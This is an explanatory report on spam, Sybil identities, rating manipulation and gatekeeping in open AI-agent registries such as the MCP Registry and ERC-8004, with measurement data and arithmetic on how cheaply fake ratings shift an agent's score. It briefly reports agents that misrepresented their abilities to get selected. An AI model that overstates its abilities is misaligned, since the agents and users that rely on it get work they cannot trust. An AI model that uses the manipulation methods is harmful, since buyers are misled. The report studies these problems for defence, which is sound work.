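# Spam, manipulation and gatekeeping in open registries of AI agents

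## What an open registry of AI agents is and how it can fail

An open registry of AI agents is a public catalogue where anyone can publish an agent, or something an agent uses, for people and other agents to find. An agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as calling tools or paying for services, to carry out a task. Registries matter more as agents come to rely on services that the agents' developers did not build and cannot inspect. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) predicts that such reliance will become the norm.

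Some entries in these catalogues are agents. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google that lets agents pass work to one another, an agent's listing is an Agent Card, a small file that gives the agent's name, a description in ordinary language, a web address, the login methods it accepts and the tasks it offers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows an example card for an invented data-analysis agent, with sample requests such as running a t-test on two groups. Other entries are MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Others are skills, which are files of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task.

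The operator of a curated registry decides what goes in. *AgentHub* (2025) gives the ChatGPT plugin store and the Alexa skills store as examples. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sets conditions for its directory of MCP servers. These include a standard secure login method for remote servers that need a login, and labels on every tool that state facts such as whether it only reads data. An open registry may also have formal requirements, but a publisher who meets them gets in without anyone judging the product.

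A registry can be open whether it is central or distributed. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) describes five designs, which range from a central list of MCP servers, through A2A cards that publishers host on their own sites, to distributed indexes with cryptographically verifiable statements about each agent. The official MCP Registry is both open and central, since anyone may publish to it and one group of maintainers runs it.

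*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, sorts deployments into tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two agents that meet. In the simplest tier, one organisation governs every agent. In the next, several organisations accept a common set of rules. In the last, which the report calls open environments, there is no central authority, nobody vouches for a stranger, and the sensible default is to treat every counterparty as untrusted. Open registries mainly serve this last tier. In one of the report's hypothetical cases, a purchasing agent needs to compare products, finds a "product comparison" service in an open directory of MCP tools and connects to it. The report says no review board exists to remove the service if it skews its comparisons. That is too strong for the official MCP Registry,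 whose maintainers can take entries down, though somebody has to notice the skew first.

### The path of a listing

The comparison service makes a convenient example to follow through the official MCP Registry, whose rules are public.

The publisher first writes the listing. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, a listing contains a unique name, where to find the program, how to run it, and other details such as a description. The program is stored elsewhere, on a package site such as npm or on the publisher's own machine. Nobody checks the description against the program at this point. When the Model Context Protocol (2025) project announced the registry's launch, it described the contents as publishers' "self-reported information".

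Before the registry stores the entry, its software checks that the publisher controls the domain or account in the entry's name. This is the only identity check that every listing must pass. A name that begins with "com.example" requires proof of control over the domain example.com, and a name tied to a GitHub account requires control of that account. This stops a stranger from publishing under a well-known company's domain. The software also enforces length limits and a fixed format, but it doesn't test whether the service can compare products. The registry relies on the package sites upstream and the directories downstream to scan the code.

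Directories then copy the entry, perhaps once an hour. A directory makes listings from elsewhere searchable and may add its own information. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* gives the example of a marketplace that adds user ratings and security scanning. The maintainers keep such judgements out of the registry's own data and ask developers of agent applications to use directories instead of the registry. Directories therefore largely determine the order in which candidates reach an agent. Any checking beyond the name is also largely left to directories, which may do none.

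When a user asks for help choosing a laptop, the buyer agent searches for a comparison tool, reads the descriptions that come back and picks the one that best fits the task. It is comparing text from its user with text from a seller. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a specification for agent infrastructure, states that such a match can help to locate candidates but cannot prove that a candidate has the ability it declares, or that anyone has authorised its use.

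Nothing can show that the listing is wrong until the agent calls the tool. If the server is dead, the agent gets an error and can move on, but a poor answer in good prose is much harder to catch. In the opening example of *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, a planning agent hires another agent from a registry to summarise the indemnification clauses of a contract. The hired agent runs on a smaller, cheaper model that doesn't reliably track which party indemnifies which. Because the model writes fluent legal language, the summary looks exactly like what the planning agent ordered.

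A skill's description can also differ from what the skill does. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) proposes narrowing this gap by having a marketplace or an outside assessor examine the skill's files, write a profile of what it can do, and sign that profile for the exact version examined. The study does not build or test such a system, and it acknowledges that the profile could be incomplete because a single trial run exercises only some of the paths through a program.

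### Flooding, manipulation and gatekeeping

Flooding is the build-up of dead, duplicate or false entries until the working ones become hard to find. It starts at publication, where adding an entry is easy and there are few checks. The clearest place to look for it is ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain.

Manipulation happens where directories rank listings and agents read them. A seller words a description, buys a rating or inflates a download count to exploit the way other agents choose, as sellers have done on ClawHub, a registry of skills for the agent framework OpenClaw. The product may well work, but the buyer agent picks it for reasons unrelated to its quality.

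Gatekeeping occurs when a few parties gain control of a registry designed to be open to anyone. A gatekeeper can decide which listings other people may publish, find, rank highly or run. Reid and colleagues describe a related process, "substrate capture", in which some agents gain outsized influence over the infrastructure that all agents use, and that influence helps them gain more. An agent with a good reputation attracts more work, which brings more ratings, so its lead grows regardless of the quality of its service. As of August 2026, they had not seen agents capture infrastructure at scale, but the companies and maintainers who run registries and directories already have a gatekeeper's powers.

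One failure can lead to another. A registry full of dead entries needs a filter, and whoever runs the filter gains some control over everyone else's listings.

Counts of bad listings need care, because neglect and fraud can look identical from outside. A developer who publishes a server over a weekend, loses interest and lets the address lapse leaves a dead entry, and so does somebody who registers a thousand names with nothing behind them. A reminder or an expiry date might deal with the developer, who misled nobody on purpose, but stopping the mass registrant requires a defence against someone who will adapt to it. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers of the official MCP Registry remove both spam and servers that do not function, and leave up those that are merely poor or buggy. They therefore do not always have to judge motive, although their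 examples of spam do point to intent, such as one server submitted repeatedly under different names, or a description full of marketing copy attached to an unrelated program.

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows that the number of registered accounts reveals little about how many agents take part. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that 184,909 agents, about 12% of the registered accounts, had posted or commented there by 6 October 2026. The other 88% could include agents whose owners tried the site once and left, and accounts that someone created in bulk and never meant to use.

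Similar names are weak evidence that agents were created in bulk. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that 6,823 of 22,020 early agents, or 31%, belonged to groups of three or more with the same base name. The largest group, "coalition_node", had 167 members, and that many strangers seem unlikely to have chosen the name independently. But the method strips endings such as "bot" and "ai" before comparing names, so it would also group agents whose unrelated creators happened to choose similar, common names.

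### Why flooding can pay

A publisher gains from one more listing when the income it expects from that listing exceeds the cost. Write *p* for the chance that the listing produces a sale, *r* for the revenue from a sale and *c* for the cost of the listing. The listing pays when

*p* × *r* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *r*.

In an invented example, a listing costs $0.01 and each sale brings in $2. Then *c* / *r* is 0.005, so one sale per 200 listings is enough to break even. A developer who puts $500 of work into one good tool needs 250 sales at the same price to recover it.

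Copies also take sales from rivals. If ten publishers each have one equally relevant listing, and 100 buyer agents each pick a listing at random and pay $2, each publisher expects ten sales, or $20. A publisher that spends $0.90 on 90 copies then holds 91 of the 100 listings and expects 91 sales, or $182, leaving nine sales for the other nine publishers. Each further copy adds less revenue than the last, but in this example it still earns more than the cent it costs until the publisher holds 415 listings.

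Real agents do not choose at random, but the example shows where a registry or directory can intervene. A directory that merges duplicates into one result removes the gain from copying. Screening lowers the expected income. If reviewers remove nine listings in ten before they sell anything, the rest need one sale per 20 listings to break even, instead of one per 200. A fee raises *c* directly. Requiring proof of a domain or an account raises it less than one might expect, because a publisher can obtain the name once and spread the cost over every listing under it. When Model Context Protocol described its registry's defences against spam, it was still only considering stricter limits on the rate of submissions.

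Writing the tools themselves also takes less effort than it used to. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK AI Security Institute in which the share of MCP tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Many of those tools may be useful, but AI authorship lets a publisher fill a catalogue with plausible entries with very little labour. The revenue doesn't have to come from a sale, since a malicious publisher may value a stolen password at far more than $2.

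### Many identities, one owner

A flood of listings is harder to spot when the listings seem to come from different people. One party can create this appearance with Sybil identities, which are many identities that it runs and presents as independent. They can defeat any process that treats the number of participants as evidence. In an example from Reid and colleagues, one agent registers identities A, B and C and uses them to report good experiences with a further identity, D. Another agent that looks up D then finds good reviews that seem independent. An agent with a bad record can also abandon its identity and return under a new name.

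Moltbook is the usual example of a registry with far more agents than people behind them. The Australian report gives over 1.5 million agents and around 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. It takes these figures from the security firm Wiz, whose researchers had found the site's database open to anyone, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* gives the same numbers. The site did not limit the rate of registration, so a simple loop could create millions of accounts, and it could not check whether an "agent" was an AI. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) raises the concern that a handful of operators could therefore make themselves look like an independent population.

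Both numbers in the ratio of agents to owners are uncertain, however. Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher behind the finding, had tested the lack of limits by registering accounts with a single agent. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* reported 500,000 such accounts, and Fortune (2026) later put the number at one million. If the published totals included Nagli's accounts, these made up roughly between a third and nearly two-thirds of the site, and the average for everyone else falls to between 35 and 59 agents per owner. The figure of 17,000 counts owner accounts, and some people may have had several. *The Moltbook Illusion* separately counted 18,651 owner accounts on the social network X, of which 31% had no followers, a sign of disposable accounts.

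Running many agents is also not deceptive unless their owner passes them off as unconnected, which makes the accounts Sybil identities. The totals don't reveal how many owners did this. Moltbook is also a forum rather than a registry, but the ease of creating many accounts matters for registries too, because a reputation system that accepts free identities cannot distinguish three satisfied customers from one seller using three names. Tying each agent to a verified person or company would help, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted issuer of such credentials and no reputation system in use that met their requirements for resisting Sybil attacks.

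### Cheap talk and the market for lemons

Even a publisher with one honest identity can write a false description. Game theorists call a claim cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to make and the listener cannot check it. The seller of a bad comparison tool can call it accurate as easily as the seller of a good one, so the word barely helps a buyer tell the tools apart. Most claims about the quality of answers are cheap talk, but other parts of a listing can be checked. A verified domain name is hard to fake, and a test call shows whether a server responds.

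In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a market can fail when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. Buyers will pay only for average quality, so sellers of good products find the price too low and leave. Average quality then falls, and the cycle can repeat until mostly the worst products remain. Akerlof called this a market for lemons, after the American word for a bad used car.

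*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* applies this account to agent registries, where the provider knows how reliable an agent is and the caller does not. The account fits best where agents pay for services. Free tools have no price to fall, so the pressure would have to come from the effort of publishing, since careful publishers spend more time than careless ones but their tools get no more use.

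Reliable information about quality is the natural remedy. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of human users in a simulated market of good and bad AI systems, argues that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption, provided that its "low accuracy" label reliably identifies the bad systems. Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty for an open registry, because somebody has to test the tools, retest them when they change, and be someone buyers have reason to believe.

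## Model Context Protocol directories: how many listed servers work

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that about half the entries in MCP server directories have no working program behind them, though the studies use different definitions of "working". Copies also often inflate the total number of entries in these studies.

### The 2025 crawl

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected listings from six directories between July and September 2025. They judged each server by its source code repository, the public folder that holds a project's code, and not by running it. Their filter excluded:

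- repositories with only a first commit (a saved change) and an empty README, the file that explains a project
- copies of someone else's repository with no changes of their own
- projects with no commit in the past twelve months
- templates that nobody had filled in.

Guo and colleagues sent repositories with fewer than five source files for review. They called a server "valid" if it passed this process, so "valid" means that it looks like a real, maintained project. The filter could reject a finished tool that needs no updates and accept a broken one that its developer edited last week. It was right about 93.5% of the time in a manual check of 500 entries. But Guo and colleagues do not seem to have applied the twelve-month rule consistently, since 21.9% of the servers they kept had been inactive for over a year.

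| Directory | Servers listed | Valid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP.so | 16,646 | 7,223 | 43.4% |
| MCP Market | 14,280 | 3,765 | 26.4% |
| Smithery | 6,751 | 2,588 | 38.3% |
| PulseMCP | 6,013 | 3,576 | 59.5% |
| MCP Servers | 2,136 | 997 | 46.7% |
| Cursor Directory | 1,600 | 1,197 | 74.8% |
| Sum of the six | 47,426 | 19,346 | 40.8% |
| After merging copies | 16,950 | 8,060 | 47.6% |

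The sum is almost three times the merged total because the same server often appears in several directories. The study's headline figure also includes a few hundred client applications, the programs that connect to servers. The study's text gives this figure as 8,656 valid entries out of 17,630, or 49.1%, but its table gives 8,401 out of 17,313, or 48.5%. The study doesn't explain the difference, but just under half of the entries are valid by either count.

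MCP.so listed 7,489 of the 8,401 valid projects (89.1%). Most of what the other directories listed was also on MCP.so, so they were not necessarily small. The crawl did not cover Glama, a directory that listed 7,675 servers at the time.

### The August 2026 random draw

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) tried to start a random sample of servers from the official MCP Registry, which held 24,135 servers on 22 August 2026. Afsar drew 400 from the 7,258 active servers that install from the package site npm and run on the user's own machine. A test program launched each server and attempted the opening handshake, in which the two sides agree on a protocol version and the features they support. The program supplied no passwords or keys, made no repairs and did not retry.

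Of the 400 servers, 195 (48.8%) completed the handshake, 150 (37.5%) never started, and two had unavailable packages. The other 53 (13.3%) needed credentials that the test did not have, and may work for customers who have them. Excluding those 53, 195 of 347 servers (56%) started. Some of the failures may also have been temporary, so Afsar treats 48.8% as a lower bound on the share that could start.

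The draw covers only local npm packages, which made up about 30% of the registry. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) report the best recent figures for remote servers, which run on the publisher's machines, in *Ads for Agents*. On 12 November 2026 they sent a handshake to 332,130 addresses, and 101,363 (30.5%) completed it. Another 159,724 required credentials, and the remaining 21% or so neither answered properly nor asked for a login. This 21% is not a failure rate for directories, because many of the addresses came from other sources, such as public records of web certificates.

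In a much smaller test that did start from directories, *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) tried 179 remote servers from the official registry and Smithery. Only 76 (42.5%) accepted a connection within five seconds, and accepting a connection is easier than completing a handshake. The sample also overrepresented popular servers, since a third of the Smithery servers came from its 50 most used.

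### Why popular servers give the wrong impression

Afsar ran the same test on 24 hand-picked servers, a mix of reference examples and popular community projects. Sixteen (66.7%) completed the handshake.

Such a gap is expected because people recommend servers they have managed to run, so a list of popular servers leaves out most of the broken ones. Suppose a registry has 1,000 servers, and 90 of the 100 popular ones work but only 396 of the other 900 do. A researcher who tests only the popular servers will find that 90% work, while about 49% of all servers in the registry do.

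The size of the real gap is uncertain because the hand-picked sample had only 24 servers, and the true rate for servers of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 82%. But the same bias appeared in optional safety labels, such as those for tools that only read data. These labels were missing from 58.8% of tools in the random draw and 41.5% in the hand-picked sample.

Repairing servers before testing them also hides failures. Afsar cites MCPZoo, a project that used AI agents to fix broken servers and got 37,288 of 64,611 ready for testing. Repairs make sense for a security study, which needs running servers to examine, but an ordinary buyer agent has no one to fix the broken servers it finds.

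### Neglect or mass copying

If publishers had flooded the registry with copies to win more sales, the same descriptions should appear under many names. Afsar checked for this by comparing the 2,756 distinct tools that the 195 running servers offered, scoring each pair from 0 to 1 by the words and word pairs that their names and descriptions shared.

At a threshold of 0.70, 2.8% of the tools had a near-duplicate. In every case the near-duplicate was on the same server, where one project had written similar tools for listing, fetching and creating the same kind of item.

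The speed at which servers stop working also fits neglect better than mass copying. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested remote servers from 1,869 Smithery projects every week and found that the working share fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. They attribute the drop mainly to compatibility problems as the software changed. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) found an even faster loss. Of 464 remote servers confirmed in July 2026, 193 had disappeared about three days later. Padilla compares the pace of deployment to that of weekend projects.

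Decay may not explain all of the failures, because the official registry is young. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, recorded its growth from 3,510 to 18,966 servers in 89 days, so most of its entries were at most a few months old when Afsar drew the sample. Some of the servers that failed probably only ever ran on their developer's machine.

Afsar's duplication test used a sample of 400 servers, which was likely to reveal large floods of copies but could easily miss small ones. Each server had about a 5.5% chance of being drawn, and about half of those drawn started. If one publisher had 100 copies in the pool, the chance that at least two reached the comparison was about 75%. With ten copies, it was about 3%.

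The test also could not cover the tools of servers that never started, where empty spam is most likely. For this reason, Afsar also compared the short package descriptions, which exist even for dead packages, and again found no near-duplicates. Afsar calls this a weak test because it does not examine the code. A publisher who has a language model write a new description for each copy would pass both comparisons.

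There is some evidence that servers with different descriptions share copied code. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (Kim, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the code of 7,508 MCP repositories, excluding pairs by the same developer. It found that 441 repositories belonged to at least one highly similar pair by one measure, and 391 by another. The team checked 20 such pairs by hand for each measure and confirmed 60% as clones for the first and 85% for the second.

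The true extent of cloning is probably larger. The team also checked 20 of the 107,481 pairs that scored from 40 to 60 on the first measure, which runs from 0 to 100, and found that five were clones. But cloned code isn't necessarily spam. A developer who adapts someone else's server for a new purpose produces a clone that may be useful.

Similar functions are even weaker evidence of copying. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) found 18 tools from different servers that all send email through Gmail. The tools were written in several programming languages and were last updated between 15 and 480 days before the study.

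### Counting the same server several times

Because directories copy their listings from elsewhere, anyone who adds up their totals counts the same servers again and again.

A widely quoted figure of 67,057 MCP servers adds up entries from six registries. Li and Gao (2025) collected them in June and July 2025 for *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*. They note that some of the links lead to the same repository, so the number of distinct servers must be lower.

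Four of the six registries in their study only index servers hosted elsewhere. Of the 52,539 entries in those four, only 1,379 (2.6%) had a dead link. A link to an abandoned project still opens, so this test misses abandoned projects that the 2025 crawl counted as failures. For 212 of the dead links, anyone could register the GitHub account behind the link, which would let an attacker put a new program behind an old listing.

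Guo and colleagues give two sets of figures for the overlap between directories. In one, 41.9% of projects appear in more than one directory and 6.9% in four or more. In the other, the figures are 32.3% and 5.5%. Neither set fits the table above, where 8,060 valid servers have 19,346 listings, an average of 2.4 each. Even the higher percentages allow an average of at most about two. One possible explanation is that the same directory sometimes lists a project more than once.

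Newer data, reported by Tang and colleagues in October 2026, show the same pattern. They cover 414,733 records from 17 directories. Of these, 368,754 led to an accessible repository containing code, but they came from only 124,267 distinct projects, an average of about three listings per project. One Chinese site, mcpmarket.cn, had 134,905 valid listings, more than the distinct projects on all 17 sites combined, so it very likely lists many projects more than once. MCP.so had 15,922, which is at most 13% of the distinct projects. Its 89.1% share in 2025 depended heavily on which directories the crawl included.

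Tang and colleagues accepted 89% of the records as valid, compared with about half in the 2025 crawl. The higher share does not show improvement, because they did not exclude inactive projects.

Old versions and unpublished packages can also inflate a total. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), the official registry held 72,606 version records for 21,643 servers in August 2026. Pouryousef and colleagues found that 30% of the package names in their census had no published release, mostly because directories had listed repositories that nobody had turned into a package.

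### Evidence at publication

A registry could ask for proof that a program works before listing it. *AgentHub* proposes a registry for agents in which every entry has a manifest, a structured file that software can check. The manifest lists the agent's capabilities, its inputs and outputs, the permissions it needs and the other software it depends on. The registry rejects manifests with missing or malformed fields. Evidence records link each claim to a test, including its settings and results, so that others can repeat it. A log marks each version as active, deprecated, retired or revoked, and searches leave out defunct versions.

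The format check would stop some empty placeholders, but probably not many broken servers. Afsar found no serious format errors in any of the 2,766 tools that the running servers advertised, and a false claim can be well formed. Evidence that others can re-run is a stronger filter, since a server that never starts cannot pass a repeat test. It could have caught many of the 37.5% in Afsar's sample. In the prototype, however, publishers attach evidence in a separate step. To keep dead servers out, a registry would have to require this evidence for listing, and someone would have to run the tests.

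Even then, the evidence applies to one version. A remote server can pass a check and go offline days later, and the log helps only if somebody notices. *AgentHub* leaves automatic detection of abandoned agents to future work.

The requirements would burden small publishers most. Someone who wrote a tool in a weekend would also have to write the manifest, build a repeatable test, store its results and repeat much of this for each new version. *AgentHub* doesn't estimate how long this takes. A company can spread the work over many products, and a spammer can generate manifests automatically, so strict paperwork without real tests could drive away hobbyists without stopping spammers.

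The prototype's only reported test, of search, used eight agents with overlapping skills and 24 requests, each with one intended best match. Searching the agents' descriptions put the right agent first 83% of the time and took 0.57 seconds. Interviewing the leading candidates as well took 101 seconds and lowered the figure to 74%, although the right agent was slightly more often in the top three. Some agents misrepresented their abilities to get selected, a problem that also affects ordinary tool descriptions. *AgentHub* proposes further tests with spam and deliberately inflated claims, as well as measurements of the effort that publishing takes, but reports no results.

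## ERC-8004: empty registrations and purchasable reputations

Most dead entries in MCP directories look neglected. ERC-8004 has a larger share of empty entries, and tens of thousands of its listings have the same text. Marco De Rossi, Davide Crapis, Jordan Ellis and Erik Reppel proposed the standard in 2025 to let agents find each other and decide whether to trust unfamiliar agents without a central operator. It runs on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together. Its contracts, the programs that a blockchain runs, went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Anyone who pays a small transaction fee can register an agent or rate someone else's.

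### What the three registries store

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and records the address, or blockchain account, that owns it. Each registration is a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique digital item that the owner can transfer to another address. The owner can add a wallet for payments. The entry can also link to a registration file with the agent's name, description and services, but the registry does not require this link or check where it leads.

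Each feedback record in the Reputation Registry contains the rated agent's number, the reviewer's address, a numerical value and up to two tags for what the value measures, such as "uptime" or "reachable". A reviewer can also link to a file with supporting evidence. The contract keeps no overall score, but it can average the records a caller selects by reviewer and tag. Anyone except an agent's registered owner or authorised operator may rate it.

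The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, which could be better evidence than the other two registries provide. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that no deployment of it was observed on a main network during the months studied.

### Empty registrations

Xiong and colleagues collected registrations and feedback from Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a blockchain from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Their data run from the launch of ERC-8004 to 13 May 2026.

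| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file with a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Of the 173,473 registrations, roughly 12,000 (7%) had a valid file with a declared service. The study's abstract describes these services as live, but a file only had to declare a service to be counted. The share with a working service is probably lower, since more than a third of the MCP servers in Afsar's random sample never started.

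The definition of "valid" is strict, because one field in the file must match the standard's identifier exactly. Counting files in any format makes little difference to the result. The shares with a declared service are then 3.5% on Ethereum, 5.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 15.9% on Base.

Few of the placeholders seem to be for agents that will launch later, though an owner may have a good reason to reserve an identity early. Owners added a missing link after registration in 1% to 13% of registrations, depending on the chain, usually within a day. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard define a single test for whether an agent is live, and that search tools hide agents that fail it.

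On BNB Smart Chain, about 79% of agents had a valid file, but the files contained little of use. One description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", appears on 49,187 agents, almost all of them on this chain, where they make up more than half of all registrations. Across the three chains, the 98,702 agents with descriptions long and clear enough to analyse shared only 14,530 different texts. Afsar looked for this kind of repetition in the MCP Registry and did not find it.

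### Platforms that register for their users

Ownership is also concentrated. Xiong and colleagues found that the 50 addresses with the most new registrations on each chain, 150 in all, received 48,260 agents, or 28% of the total.

Both spammers and platforms that register agents for their customers would leave such a record. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 registrations on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Execution Market, another platform, sent 125 of its 194 registrations to 40 addresses. Olas kept 605 agents in one contract, each linked to a separate service. Platforms of this kind account for about 10,000 of the 48,260 agents.

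Among the recipients that the researchers could not link to any project, the largest were an address with 3,200 agents on BNB Smart Chain and one with 2,500 on Ethereum. The Ethereum address used a batch minter, a contract that creates many registrations at once. Batch registration was most common among agents with poor or missing files and no later activity, and rare among the most complete and active agents.

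About 38,500 agents in the sample have no identified source, including the 5,700 at these two addresses. Where a platform is responsible, that explains why one address received thousands of agents, but not why so few agents declare a service. The repeated trading description could also come from a platform that gives every user a default agent. The registrations might then belong to thousands of real people, but a buyer agent searching for a service would still have to sort through them.

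### Two counts that do not match

The later study *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher total of 386,665 identities on 26 networks as of 3 August 2026.

| | Xiong and colleagues, 13 May | Jin and colleagues, 3 August |
|---|---|---|
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 238,206 |
| Base | 50,985 | 40,591 |
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 29,172 |
| 23 other networks | not covered | 78,696 |
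| Total | 173,473 | 386,665 |

Networks that the first study didn't cover account for 78,696 of the difference. Most of the rest comes from BNB Smart Chain, where the count rose by about 148,000 in less than three months.

The registration counts for Base and Ethereum fell between the two studies. A blockchain keeps its past events, so the counts should not have fallen if both studies included every registration ever made. Xiong and colleagues read the registration events directly, while Jin and colleagues took totals from a public statistics service, which may leave out some entries, such as ones it has not yet processed. The feedback count for BNB Smart Chain also fell, from 29,444 records to 11,705, while the count for Base rose from 122,798 to 418,959.

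The two totals therefore do not give a reliable growth rate, but registrations on BNB Smart Chain clearly grew fast, because a service that omits entries would understate the rise. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that the total on a public tracker had passed 550,000 by October.

Useful agents were still a small minority in the August data. Jin and colleagues found that 20,922 identities, or 5.4%, listed an MCP service. They linked a sample of these to 605 wallets, of which 445 had sent at least one successful transaction since January, although this does not show that the listed services work.

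### What a trustworthy score needs

An agent choosing among these listings might turn to the ratings. Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for an average rating to be a useful sign of trust. The values must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few hostile reviewers must not be able to move the average wherever they like. Each rating must reflect a real interaction. Manipulation must cost more than it can earn.

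The ratings fail the first condition because reviewers use the value field for very different quantities. The standard allows scores, yes-or-no answers, percentages, response times and revenue in dollars. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of those were revenues. An agent with a quality score of 90 and a value of 1 for "reachable" has a meaningless average of 45.5.

Selecting a single tag helps only if reviewers use it the same way. On Ethereum, half of the 19 values under the tag "review" were 4 or less and a quarter were 86 or more, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. Other tags carry no information, since all 2,946 values for "trade" on Base were 0 and all 957 for "miner-vouch" were 1. For agents registered on several chains, scores on one chain also did not correlate significantly with scores on another.

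### How many ratings it takes to move an average

The second condition fails because the contract accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and an attacker wants to move the mean to a target *t*. The existing ratings add up to *nm*. After one more rating of value *x*, the mean is

(*nm* + *x*) / (*n* + 1).

Setting this equal to *t* and solving for *x* gives

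*x* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

A single rating can therefore outweigh any number of earlier honest ones. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean down to zero.

A cap on values makes the attack harder. If no rating can exceed *V*, the attacker's best choice is to submit *k* ratings of exactly *V*. The mean reaches the target when

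(*nm* + *kV*) / (*n* + *k*) ≥ *t*.

Multiplying out gives *nm* + *kV* ≥ *nt* + *kt*, or *k*(*V* − *t*) ≥ *n*(*t* − *m*). For a target between the current mean and the cap, the number of ratings needed is

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) / (*V* − *t*), rounded up.

If an agent has four ratings that average 80 and ratings are capped at 100, the formula gives 4 × 10 / 10 = 4 as the number of ratings of 100 needed to raise the average to 90. The eight ratings then total 320 + 400 = 720, and their mean is 90. A typical feedback record costs $0.0027 in transaction fees on Base, so the attack costs about $0.011. Without the cap, a single rating of 130 would be enough.

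The number of ratings the attacker needs now grows with the number of honest ones. If the same agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 80, the attacker would need to add another 1,552, which would still cost only about $4.20.

A seller may find it even cheaper to sabotage a rival than to promote its own agent, because lowering a good score can take fewer ratings than raising a poor one. If the lowest possible rating is 0, then by the same reasoning it takes *n*(*m* − *t*) / *t* zeros to bring the mean of *n* ratings down from *m* to *t*. An attacker needs six zeros to push an agent with 100 ratings averaging 95 below 90, but 50 perfect scores to lift an agent with 100 ratings averaging 85 to 90.

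Few agents have close to 100 ratings. Rated agents average 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one top rating is enough to raise the median agent's score to 90 on each chain, and that five or fewer could raise more than 60% of agents to 95.

### Ratings without evidence, and what they cost

The third condition, that ratings reflect real interactions, is harder to test because most agents do their work outside the blockchain. Reviewers can attach proof of payment or a link to a task, but 95% to 100% of records had neither, depending on the chain.

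Some reviewers may have used an agent without attaching the evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also checked payment records. The x402 protocol lets agents pay for individual web requests in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The other reviewers didn't necessarily invent their ratings, since they could have used a free agent or paid from another wallet, but nothing in the public record links their feedback to a purchase.

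For the fourth condition, the study compares the cost of a rating with the money agents have received. The median cost of a rating is $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Among agents on Base with at least one payment that the researchers could attribute to them, the median amount received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median amount is 259 times the median cost of a rating on Base.

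That ratio overstates the incentive to buy ratings, because a seller gains only the profit on the extra sales a better score brings, not its past income. But a rating costs only about a quarter of a cent, so the extra sales do not have to be worth much. The larger limit is that most agents have no recorded payments, so a higher score may be worth nothing to them.

### Reviewers with a common source of money

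Owners can easily evade the ban on rating their own agents by reviewing them from a second wallet. But the new wallet needs money for transaction fees, and the transfer that funds it is public. Xiong and colleagues used these transfers to look for Sybil identities.

They identified the first address to send each reviewer the blockchain's own currency. If address A first funded B, and B first funded C, they traced both B and C back to A. They treated reviewers with the same original funder as a coordinated group. They combined groups across chains when the same address had funded reviewers on each.

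| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in score for agents that kept some feedback | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

A second set of results in the study differs by a few points, with 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4% of rated agents left without feedback once the flagged reviewers are removed. In both sets, most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base lose all their feedback.

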